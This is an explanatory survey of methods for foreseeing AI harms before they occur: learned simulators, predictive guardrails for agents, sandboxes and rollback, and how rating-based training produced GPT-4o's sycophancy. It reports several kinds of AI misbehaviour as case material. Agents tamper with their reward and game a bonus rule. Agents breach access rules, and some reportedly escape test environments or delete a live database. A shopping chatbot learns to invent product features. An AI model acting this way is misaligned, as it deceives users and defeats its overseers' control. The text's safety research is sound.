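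## People judging imagined dangers in a learned simulator

A person who blocks an agent's moves has to watch it head for real danger, and any dangerous move they miss does real harm. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), in which the person instead judges imagined dangers in a world model, a learned simulator of the environment. They tested it on simple two-dimensional tasks, with a script in place of the person. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested it in a 3D world with real people.

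### From safe recordings to a plan

The 3D version works as follows:

1. People explore the environment while trying to stay safe, and the program records what they see and do.
2. A world model learns from the recordings to predict the next images from the images so far and the agent's next actions.
3. The program feeds the world model new sequences of actions, and the world model generates short clips of what would happen, including clips of dangerous behaviour.
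4. People watch the clips and rate every moment.
5. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict the ratings from the images.
6. The program generates new clips with the help of the reward model, and people rate those too, until they are satisfied with its predictions.
7. The agent starts work in the real environment and plans with both models. It tries out 128 random action sequences in the world model, carries out the first half of the one with the highest total predicted rating, and plans again.

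People rate a clip by drawing a curve, called a reward sketch, with the mouse while moving through the clip. In the 3D test, the agent had to collect apples. The curve rose towards 1 as the agent approached an apple and dropped straight to −1 when the agent got too close to a danger.

Suppose an agent imagines two routes. The longer one avoids a cliff and has predicted ratings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 at three moments. The shorter one passes the cliff's edge and has predicted ratings of 0.5, −1 and 0.8. The totals are 1.6 and 0.3, so the agent takes the longer route, even though it has never been near the edge in reality or in training.

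### Searching for the best and worst clips

Random actions seldom produce informative clips. In the 3D test, only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple. Once there is a rough reward model, the program can produce more informative clips by gradually adjusting the actions in a clip until the predicted reward is as high or as low as possible.

The high-reward clips expose places where the reward model predicts too much reward. These errors matter most because an agent that plans for predicted reward goes wherever the prediction is highest, even if the prediction is wrong. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The first examples showed it moving up and to the right until it reached the goal, and the reward model wrongly extrapolated that going farther was also good. The first high-reward queries therefore placed the agent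 in the far corner, well past the goal. The simulated user rated that position as neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

The low-reward clips supply examples of danger, which safe recordings lack, and let a person check what the reward model scores as dangerous. In a car-racing game, these clips showed the car leaving the road as fast as it could. Removing them hurt performance in that game more than removing any other kind. Reddy and colleagues also generated clips that several copies of the reward model scored differently, and clips unlike any the user had rated.

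In the trap task, ReQueST's final reward model recognized every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models learned only from real runs failed 75% of the time. But the task favoured ReQueST, because real training runs started far from the trap and rarely reached it, while ReQueST let people judge any point on the map. When testing started from the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used real runs, and sometimes did worse.

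### Apples beside a cliff

In the 3D test, an arena held two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge. The other version had two red blocks that the agent mustn't touch. The distance between the blocks determined an ordinary learner's reward, so the learner could tamper with its reward by moving them.

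Twenty people explored for eight hours each, or 160 person-hours, and made about 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds. One person then spent ten hours rating 700 clips. The recordings took most of the labour, but people could reuse them for another task in the same arena, which would need only new ratings.

In the cliff version, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than standard reinforcement learning, depending on arena size. The ReQueST agent ate about two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. The standard agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. In the version with blocks, the standard agent pushed them apart to keep its reward high and hardly did the task. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, though its agent touched the blocks fairly often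 in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

All the unsafe events during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the human explorers, because the agent trained only in the simulator. Even a 1% fall rate would mean 150 falls in 15,000 recordings. The work was monotonous, and some explorers spent whole recordings standing idle or walking in a straight line. Rahtz and colleagues say they didn't try very hard to prevent falls, and suggest rewarding people for being careful. Another option is to record people who already do the task for a living, which adds no new risk.

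People did not judge one part of the reward. Ratings were highest right next to an apple, so an agent that followed them would have stood there and never eaten it. The researchers therefore wrote a rule that added 100 points whenever the predicted rating was high and then suddenly dropped, which usually meant that an apple had disappeared. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away to collect the bonus, and then did it again. The search for high-reward clips covered only the reward model, not this rule. The bonus was also large compared with the penalty for danger. Ten steps beside the cliff lost the agent 10 points, so a plan could include them to reach an apple. A separate safety constraint would have ruled out such plans.

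### Training without the unsafe recordings

Rahtz and colleagues tested whether ReQueST needed the explorers' falls. If the world model could represent the danger only after training on recordings of falls, the method would just have moved the harm from the agent to the explorers. The researchers removed every recording that contained an unsafe event, trained a new world model, collected new ratings and trained new reward models. The agent's safety in the final tests didn't change significantly, either at the cliff or around the blocks.

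This probably worked because the raters could recognize the danger without seeing a fall. The explorers had instructions to visit the edges of the arena, so even the safe recordings contained many views from close to the drop. The raters already knew that falling was bad and gave the lowest rating as soon as the agent came too close. The world model only had to generate a recognizable picture of the edge and didn't have to predict what happened beyond it.

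Recordings of ordinary work may lack close views of the edge, because careful workers stay well away from it. Safer recordings can therefore give the world model less information about the places where it most needs to be accurate.

Some dangers also arise without gradual warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the cup is safe until the gripper opens. They suggest recording people dropping plastic cups rather than porcelain ones, in the hope that the world model will generalize.

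The reward model may learn little more about danger than how it looks. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) trained a car to stay on a grey road surrounded by green grass. It still drove well when they changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but drove much worse when they changed both.

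### Dangers with no visible sign

A rater who watches a clip can't see heat, voltage or the contents of an opaque bottle. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested such dangers on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got too hot. With a world model trained only on ordinary camera images, the arm failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. It lifted the pan every time when the model was also trained on infrared images.

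The camera-only model failed even though its training data included overheated wax, which the researchers had labeled using the infrared images. ReQueST would do even worse, because its raters would see only the ordinary pictures. Without unsafe recordings, the data might contain nothing that links a pan left on the hotplate too long to any harm.

The second task was to tilt a bottle without spilling rice, and the camera images didn't show whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. The model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

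Kim and colleagues found two partial remedies. For the pan, they trained a model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. With only an ordinary camera, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but often too early because it still couldn't detect how hot the wax was. For the bottle, they made the robot stop at a much lower predicted risk. Spills fell to 14% of trials with a full bottle, but the robot also stopped instead of pouring from an empty one 82% of the time, compared with 40% for a robot with the touch sensor. Both remedies require someone to suspect the hidden danger beforehand and either install the right sensor or collect examples of the harm.

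### When every recording ends well

A simulator trained without unsafe recordings can also fail to predict visible dangers that, unlike a cliff, depend on how events unfold. Whether two cars collide, for example, depends on what the other driver does next. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing driving models on video from the last two seconds before real crashes. The models often generated a future without a collision, because drivers in their training data had nearly always got out of dangerous situations in time and the models had learned to predict safe outcomes. A person rating the generated clips would see a near miss and might approve the action that caused the crash.

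The researchers trained a new model on routine driving and about 6,200 clips of real crashes. It predicted imminent collisions more accurately and kept false alarms low. Using footage of past crashes caused no new harm, but this approach works only for dangers that have already hurt someone and been filmed doing so.

Models of robot arms have the same bias. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, took successful recordings, altered the robot's movements and ran the altered movements to see which failed. On 484 simulated failures, a model trained further on its official data still predicted success 80% of the time. Training on other verified failures cut this to between 30% and 43%. On a real arm, the share of failures that looked like successes in the model's predictions fell from 90% to 33%. In the main simulated test, though, the share of successful movements that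 the model wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%.

This repair requires real or simulated failures, which is acceptable when the harm is as minor as a dropped cup. The control by Rahtz and colleagues therefore supports only the conclusion that safe recordings are enough when people can recognize the danger from a picture taken before anything goes wrong.

### What better video models allow

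Rahtz and colleagues hoped that developers would one day check an agent's safety entirely inside a learned simulator, but the quality of their simulator was too low for that. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours.

Newer video models are good enough for people to find some dangers this way. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind, used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace. The video model Veo then generated videos of what the robot would do. In these videos, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. The researchers repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. The simulator also ranked different versions of the robot's policy fairly accurately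 on ordinary tasks, when compared with more than 1,600 real trials. But the clips lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

People can also look for danger by playing inside the simulator, which is faster than ReQueST's search. In the car-racing game, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that ReQueST needed over three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip, so a person waited about four hours for 75 clips. In their method, the person drives the simulated car for five minutes and goes off the road on purpose. This produced more varied clips and somewhat better driving than ReQueST did. When people also marked which clips were unsafe, the car spent less time on the grass, but it drove more cautiously and scored lower. The simulator's training data included some deliberately unsafe driving, which the researchers recommend.

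*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) also automates the search for bad outcomes. ReQueST varies the agent's actions, but the same action can end well or badly depending on luck, so StressDream keeps the action fixed and varies the random numbers from which the video model generates a clip. It looks for a plausible version in which, say, coffee beans spill. A model that understands images judges whether they spilled, so no person has to watch. The share of risky actions detected rose from 54% to 94%, and a robot that used the method to avoid them succeeded in 71% of its tasks, up from 39%. However, "plausible" means likely according to the video model. If its training data contained no spills, the search may find none, and a dangerous action will look safe.

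## Software agents that forecast the consequences of an action

Some commands appear to work and cause harm only later. Suppose a user asks an agent to run a program that needs a newer version of Python than the computer has. The agent could install the new version for this program alone, but replacing the computer's own version is quicker. The program then runs, but later the package manager and other services that relied on the old version stop working, and the user may have to reinstall the whole system.

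Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, base this example on a case they observed. They argue that a check of the current screen and the proposed command would probably approve the upgrade, because it fixes the immediate problem. They propose a predictive guardrail, in which a language model acts as a world model and predicts an action's consequences before the agent acts. The program then allows the action, blocks it or sends it back for revision. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, which mainly checks whether the user authorized an action, a predictive guardrail evaluates what would happen next. As in ReQueST, the harm is imaginary, but the predictions are in words and nobody has to rate them.

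### How SafePred turns a forecast into a decision

SafePred works as follows:

1. Before the task starts, a language model turns written safety documents into a list of rules.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the world model reads the action, the current screen, the task, the agent's plan, its last few steps and the rules.
3. The world model describes what the screen will show next and how the action could affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an obstacle that can't be removed.
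4. It lists the rules that this outcome would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is within a set limit, the agent acts. If not, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action, which the world model checks in turn.

The world model predicts one screen and then summarizes the long-term effects. It doesn't simulate a long series of future screens, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable.

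On OS-Harm, a set of ordinary computer tasks, a GPT-4o agent with SafePred followed the rules in 99% of tasks, up from 87% without a guardrail, and completed 35% of them, up from 22%. On WASP, where web pages contain hidden instructions from an attacker, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and task completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. The best competing guardrail, which didn't forecast consequences, reached 92.9% compliance and 76.2% completion on WASP.

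These results are weaker evidence about delayed harm, which was the reason for building SafePred. Chen and colleagues classify all the WASP attacks as short-term risks. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent followed the rules 93.2% of the time without a guardrail and 100% of the time with SafePred. These percentages would match 41 and 44 of 44 tasks, a difference of only three. The forecasts also depend on the written rules, and Chen and colleagues attribute SafePred's failures to weak reasoning and poor rules.

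### A faster forecaster

Having a language model reason about every action is slow. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, measured SafePred at 7 to 19 seconds per action. At 7.7 seconds per action, it would add over six minutes to a task with 50 actions. Their own guardrail takes about 25 milliseconds per action, which would add just over a second to the same task.

DreamGuard is fast because it uses a small neural network that keeps a summary of the run so far and updates it at each step. The network predicts the next summary from the current one and the proposed action. It then calculates one score for the danger of this action and another for danger that has built up over the run. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link to the folder. Each step looks routine, but together they make a confidential file public.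 DreamGuard blocks an action if the first score is too high, and puts it on hold if the combined evidence is too strong.

DreamGuard's network learns from recorded runs in which people have checked which step was the first harmful one, so it needs records of runs that went wrong before it can recognize the early signs. The steps shortly before the first harmful one also count as partly dangerous, and less so the earlier they come. A walking robot's safety critic uses its discount factor in the same way, to assign some of the danger of a fall to the moments before it.

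On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds over several steps, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs. These percentages fit 26 of 27 unsafe runs and 1 of 27 safe ones, so the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. The network had trained on other runs from the same benchmark. On AgentDojo, which it had not trained on, DreamGuard raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe runs and missed 23% of unsafe ones.

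In the same tests, SafePred flagged only 37% of the unsafe SafetyDrift runs. This doesn't directly contradict its 99% compliance rate. Chen and colleagues measured how often an agent followed the rules when it could revise its actions, and the agent usually followed them anyway. Lin and colleagues counted only runs known to be unsafe. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about results from a guardrail's own developers.

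### Optional and binding forecasts

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, weren't proposing a guardrail of their own. They compared three conditions:

- The agent acts without a forecast.
- The agent can request a forecast and is free to ignore it.
- The forecast is binding. The guardrail checks proposed actions and blocks those it considers too risky, and the agent has to propose something else.

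They tested four agent models in two environments. HarnessAudit has digital office tasks with limits on which tools and data the agent may use. IS-Bench has simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. In the main comparison, the model running each agent also made its forecasts.

These are the results for the digital tasks. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the safety score falls when the agent oversteps its limits.

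| Agent model | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: binding | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

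Binding forecasts made all four agents safer. Qwen still completed almost as much work, but GLM's completion score fell by more than eight points. The agents also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes), about 850,000 per task instead of 135,000.

The household results were worse. Without forecasts, the agents completed 78% to 99% of tasks, but the benchmark could confirm safe completion in only 20% to 28%. Binding forecasts raised this share from 20% to 33% for Gemini and lowered it for the other three agents. They also roughly tripled token use.

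In one household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The world model correctly forecast the danger, and the guardrail blocked the action with a suggestion to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model rated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, and the guardrail allowed the action even though the forecast still described the strip as live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

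Optional forecasts lowered the safety score for two of the four models in the digital tasks. Agents requested a forecast in only 25% to 47% of those tasks and in at most 16% of the household tasks. Some treated a favourable forecast as permission. One agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report because filing was irreversible. The forecast showed no risk, so the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of its access rules.

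Agents can fail to benefit from forecasts even when the forecasts are correct. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine older models try out actions in an exact copy of the environment, so the predictions were correct. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake and pushing boxes to their targets. Access to the copy lowered average success for six of the nine models, in one case from 35% to 27%, and raised it by one or two percentage points for two others. When the researchers made the agents simulate before acting, the results got even worse.

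Models used the simulator on anywhere from 7% to nearly all of these tasks. In a separate test with questions about images, five of the nine models consulted the video model that supplied predictions less than 1% of the time. Across the study, agents misused about 15% of predictions. Some kept making new plans without making progress, and others simulated only their first idea and took the result as confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should simulate several options and compare them.

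### Why accuracy misleads when harm is rare

A forecaster can be right about almost every action and still miss most of the harm. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. Three forecasters might perform like this:

| Forecaster | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts no harm | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98.0% | 100% |
| Rarely warns | 8 of 20 | 4 | 98.4% | 60% |
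| Often warns | 16 of 20 | 60 | 93.6% | 20% |

The forecaster with the lowest accuracy catches the most harmful actions, but it also raises almost four false alarms for each one it catches. That many false alarms may be acceptable when the harm is a deleted database but not when it is a misspelled file name. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it gives missed harms and false alarms equal weight.

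Zhao and colleagues tested seven models as forecasters on recorded runs. Some models had fairly high accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. Giving a model the full rules for the task could improve detection, much as stating the user's limits helped the checkers in coding agents.

The models also tended to be worse at detecting risks further ahead. They had to predict whether each action in a sequence would be risky, starting with the proposed action and covering up to six actions in the digital tasks and three in the household ones. Several models detected a much smaller share of risks beyond the first action, even when their accuracy stayed about the same. The decline wasn't steady, and it was comparatively small for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments.

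This test is harder than predicting the consequences of one action, because the forecaster also has to predict what the agent will do next. If it misses a risk three steps ahead, the risk may come from a choice the agent hadn't yet made. But a guardrail meant to stop an agent from drifting into danger has the same difficulty.

### Forecasts that are wrong on purpose

To find out whether the content of the forecasts mattered, Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted them. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B in the digital tasks:

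| What the guardrail used | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal binding forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Correct verdict format, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Trial run on a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

In the third row, the researchers kept the world model's judgment of whether an action was risky but replaced its explanation with irrelevant text. The agent could no longer learn why the guardrail had blocked an action, which probably made it harder to find a safe way to finish the task. The risk judgment was still there, so the high safety score doesn't show that the forecasts were useless.

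The inverted forecasts reversed that judgment too, making risky actions look safe and safe ones look risky. Unexpectedly, the safety score was higher than with normal forecasts. Most proposed actions are harmless, so presumably the inverted guardrail blocked most of them and the agent did too little to break many rules. With Gemini, inverted forecasts gave a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

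A guardrail can therefore appear to make an agent safer partly because the agent does less, as with the risk-averse learners in the lava world that hardly moved. Inaction probably explains little of Qwen's improvement with normal forecasts, since its completion score fell by only 1.2 points. It may explain more of GLM's improvement, since GLM's completion score fell much further.

### Trying the action on a copy

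A program can carry out an action in a sandbox, a closed-off copy of the system, instead of predicting what the action will do. In the Python example, it would copy the computer, upgrade Python on the copy and check whether the package manager still worked. This doesn't require a model of which services depend on which version, but someone has to choose what to check.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced the binding forecasts with trial runs, safety hardly changed for Qwen and GLM, but Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score rose slightly. All three models still committed violations, partly because each trial run tested a single action and couldn't show what the agent would do later.

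A copy also has to include whatever the action might damage. Programmers can copy files and databases, but they usually can't copy another company's servers or the people who will read an email. The copy must be closed off from real systems too. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) report that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly closed test environments and hacked outside organizations. The PocketOS agent was also working in a test copy when it deleted the live database.

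### Undoing the action afterwards

Rollback means letting the agent act and restoring the earlier state if the result is bad. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, used it in a grid world where an agent has to walk along the edge of a cliff. When a step turned out much worse than expected, the program penalized the agent and returned it to its previous position. Falls dropped by more than 99.8%. Restoring the earlier state is easy in this setting because it is just a position on a map.

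Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for fully undoing a software agent's action:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS failed the second requirement, because it needed Railway's help to recover its data.

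Restoring a backup can also cause new harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed it. Restoring the version from before the agent's edit erased the other writer's work. A program that merged the versions kept both sets of changes if they were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved if they overlapped.

Many actions can't be undone at all. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use on a five-step scale of reversibility. They put 333 in the safest class and 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible one. These ratings are drafts. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help and changed 73, nearly always to a less reversible class.

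*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an agent's memory is much easier to restore than the outside world. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working memory and its computing environment together, but keeps information from the failed attempt so the agent can try something else. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the systems it covers, and notes that nothing inside an agent can repair an irreversible effect outside it.

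*Cordon* (2026) combines features of a trial run and a rollback. It delays irreversible effects, such as sending a file, until it can check the whole task. The check includes where the data came from, so it could help with harms that build up over several steps, like the office agent's request to send invoice data to an auditor. But Cordon can't delay an email if the agent needs the reply to continue.

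Trial runs can't reveal some harms, and rollback can't undo them. Suppose an agent emails a customer the wrong instructions for repairing a gas heater. A sandbox test shows no problem, because nobody there reads the email. A real customer may follow the instructions within minutes, and deleting the email afterwards won't reverse an injury or damage to the heater. Rollback also fails if damage appears only after the last good backup has expired, and a short trial run would end too early to reveal that damage. To prevent such harms, a person or a program has to foresee them, and forecasts tend to be least reliable when the danger is several steps away.

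## Chatbots trained on immediate approval

When a chatbot gives someone bad advice, the harm usually comes after the conversation has ended, and the developer may never hear about it. The developer does get the user's rating, often within seconds. Developers use these ratings as a proxy signal and train new versions to earn higher ratings. But the user gives the rating before acting on the advice, and may like an answer because it sounds confident or confirms something they already believe.

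### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

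OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

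The update generally did well in tests before release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the good test results against a few testers' impressions and released the update.

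The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please users would do well in training and in the test for the same reason.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. People noticed the problem quickly because they could see the flattery in their conversations. Harm from acting on bad advice would have taken longer to appear, and OpenAI didn't estimate how much there was in either of its two accounts of the episode.

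In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. A few days later, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Problems with a model's behaviour or personality could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and testers' impressions would count for more. OpenAI also admitted it hadn't focused enough on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

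### When a rating can stand in for later harm

Medical researchers often use proxies because waiting for the real outcome takes too long. A cancer trial, for example, may measure whether tumours shrink instead of how long patients live. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out when this is valid. The proxy has to predict the real outcome, and once we know the proxy, knowing which treatment a patient received must tell us nothing more about that outcome. For a chatbot, the condition would be:

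P(later harm | rating, version) = P(later harm | rating)

Two users who give the same rating must have the same risk of later harm, whichever version of the chatbot they used.

The condition fails if a treatment affects the outcome in a way that bypasses the proxy. Tumour shrinkage is a bad proxy for survival if one of the drugs has side effects that can kill patients even when their tumours shrink. Flattery can bypass a rating in the same way, by making the user happier with the conversation and also more certain of a bad plan.

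Whether a proxy is valid also depends on what researchers are comparing. Prentice notes that blood pressure may be a good proxy for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Ratings may likewise be good enough for choosing between two chatbots that differ in how well they understand questions, but not between two that differ in how much they flatter. So even if ratings have long predicted good outcomes, they may not do so for the next version of a chatbot.

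Prentice was rather pessimistic about finding proxies that meet his condition. He cited a large trial that improved blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol but didn't reduce deaths from heart disease as expected. A more recent guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls his criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

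### How flattery reverses the prediction

Suppose a developer finds that 10% of satisfied users later regret following a chatbot's advice, compared with 30% of other users. At present 70% of users are satisfied, and a new version raises this to 80%. If regret in each group stayed the same, overall regret would fall from 16% to 14%. But if the new version satisfies people by flattering them, regret among satisfied users may rise to 20%:

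| | Satisfied users | Regret among satisfied users | Regret among others | Overall regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| New version, predicted | 80% | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| New version, actual | 80% | 20% | 30% | 22% |

The developer expects regret to fall by two percentage points, but it rises by six. Even a much smaller rise in regret among satisfied users, from 10% to 12.5%, would cancel the expected benefit and leave overall regret at 16%.

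In what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a change improves the proxy but makes the real outcome worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change to a website could raise short-term engagement while fewer users stay in the long run. This can happen even if the proxy captures everything the change does, because a hidden factor may affect both the proxy and the outcome. For example, satisfied users may have asked easier questions, which would explain part of their lower regret. Making more people satisfied wouldn't make their questions easier, so regret might not fall to 14% even without flattery.

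### Combining several early signals

Measuring more than one early signal can make it harder for an effect to bypass the proxy. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines such signals into a single prediction of the later outcome. Data from an experiment show how a treatment changed the early signals. A second dataset, usually about people in the past, includes both the signals and the later outcome, and shows how the signals predict it.

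In the simplest version, the researcher multiplies the treatment's effect on each signal by that signal's weight in the prediction and adds up the results. Suppose the chatbot's developer also checks a sample of answers for accuracy. In the older data, each additional percentage point of satisfied users goes with 0.1 points less regret, and each additional point of accurate answers with 0.5 points less. If flattery raises satisfaction by 10 points and lowers accuracy by 14, the predicted change in regret is −0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 14, a rise of six points. In this example, the index predicts harm that the developer would have missed by measuring only satisfaction.

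The method has three main assumptions:

- The experiment compares like with like, which random assignment ensures.
- The early signals together meet Prentice's condition.
- The signals predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues use clickbait to show how an early measure can fail to predict a later outcome. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were probably more likely to buy. A misleading advertisement gets clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so predicting sales from clicks alone would overstate its effect. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

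Researchers tested whether short-term data could predict long-term effects, using a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, that had been followed for nine years. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and used data on 13,725 people at three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later employment. With the first six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the programme's actual effect, a rise of 6.4 percentage points in average employment over the nine years. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that an index built from short-term data also matched a measured effect on 18-month revenue after the first month. Choosing a policy directly by its short-term revenue did not detectably improve on the existing policy.

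But the two sets of data can't show whether Prentice's condition holds, because neither contains the treatment, the early signals and the later outcome for the same people. A chatbot developer can check the condition only by finding out what later happened to some users of the new version.

### Showing raters what happened next

Another remedy is to show raters the consequences before they judge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a rating given at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast of the outcome, which the chatbot can influence. Training on these ratings rewards the chatbot for raising expectations, whether or not it can meet them. In their method, a world model simulates what the user does after the conversation and how it turns out, and the rater judges the chatbot only after seeing this.

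Their main test was a simulated shop with three products. The chatbot had access to the products' prices and features, while the customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. During training, a larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings. The true value of each conversation was −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, the value was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

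These are the results for a chatbot based on the small model Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulation by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a simulation by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Customers were delighted and mostly bought the wrong thing.

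Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on a slightly newer model. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and returns were the measure of regret.

| Ratings used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True value | Regret |
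|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulation | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome were almost the same, so an A/B test that used only those would have missed a large difference in regret. However, the participants were shopping to meet requirements the researchers had given them, and the study took about five minutes. The study shows that people change their minds when they learn the outcome, but it doesn't show how well the method works for harm that takes weeks to appear.

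The method also needs a simulation that includes the harm. This is easy in the shop, where a program can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but there is nothing similar to look up for advice about leaving a partner or stopping a medicine. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator's mistakes don't give the chatbot a reason to mislead people, as long as the chatbot's claims don't influence the simulated outcome. This explains why even the chatbot's own model worked fairly well as a simulator. But if the simulator never shows a certain side effect, raters can't penalize advice that causes it.

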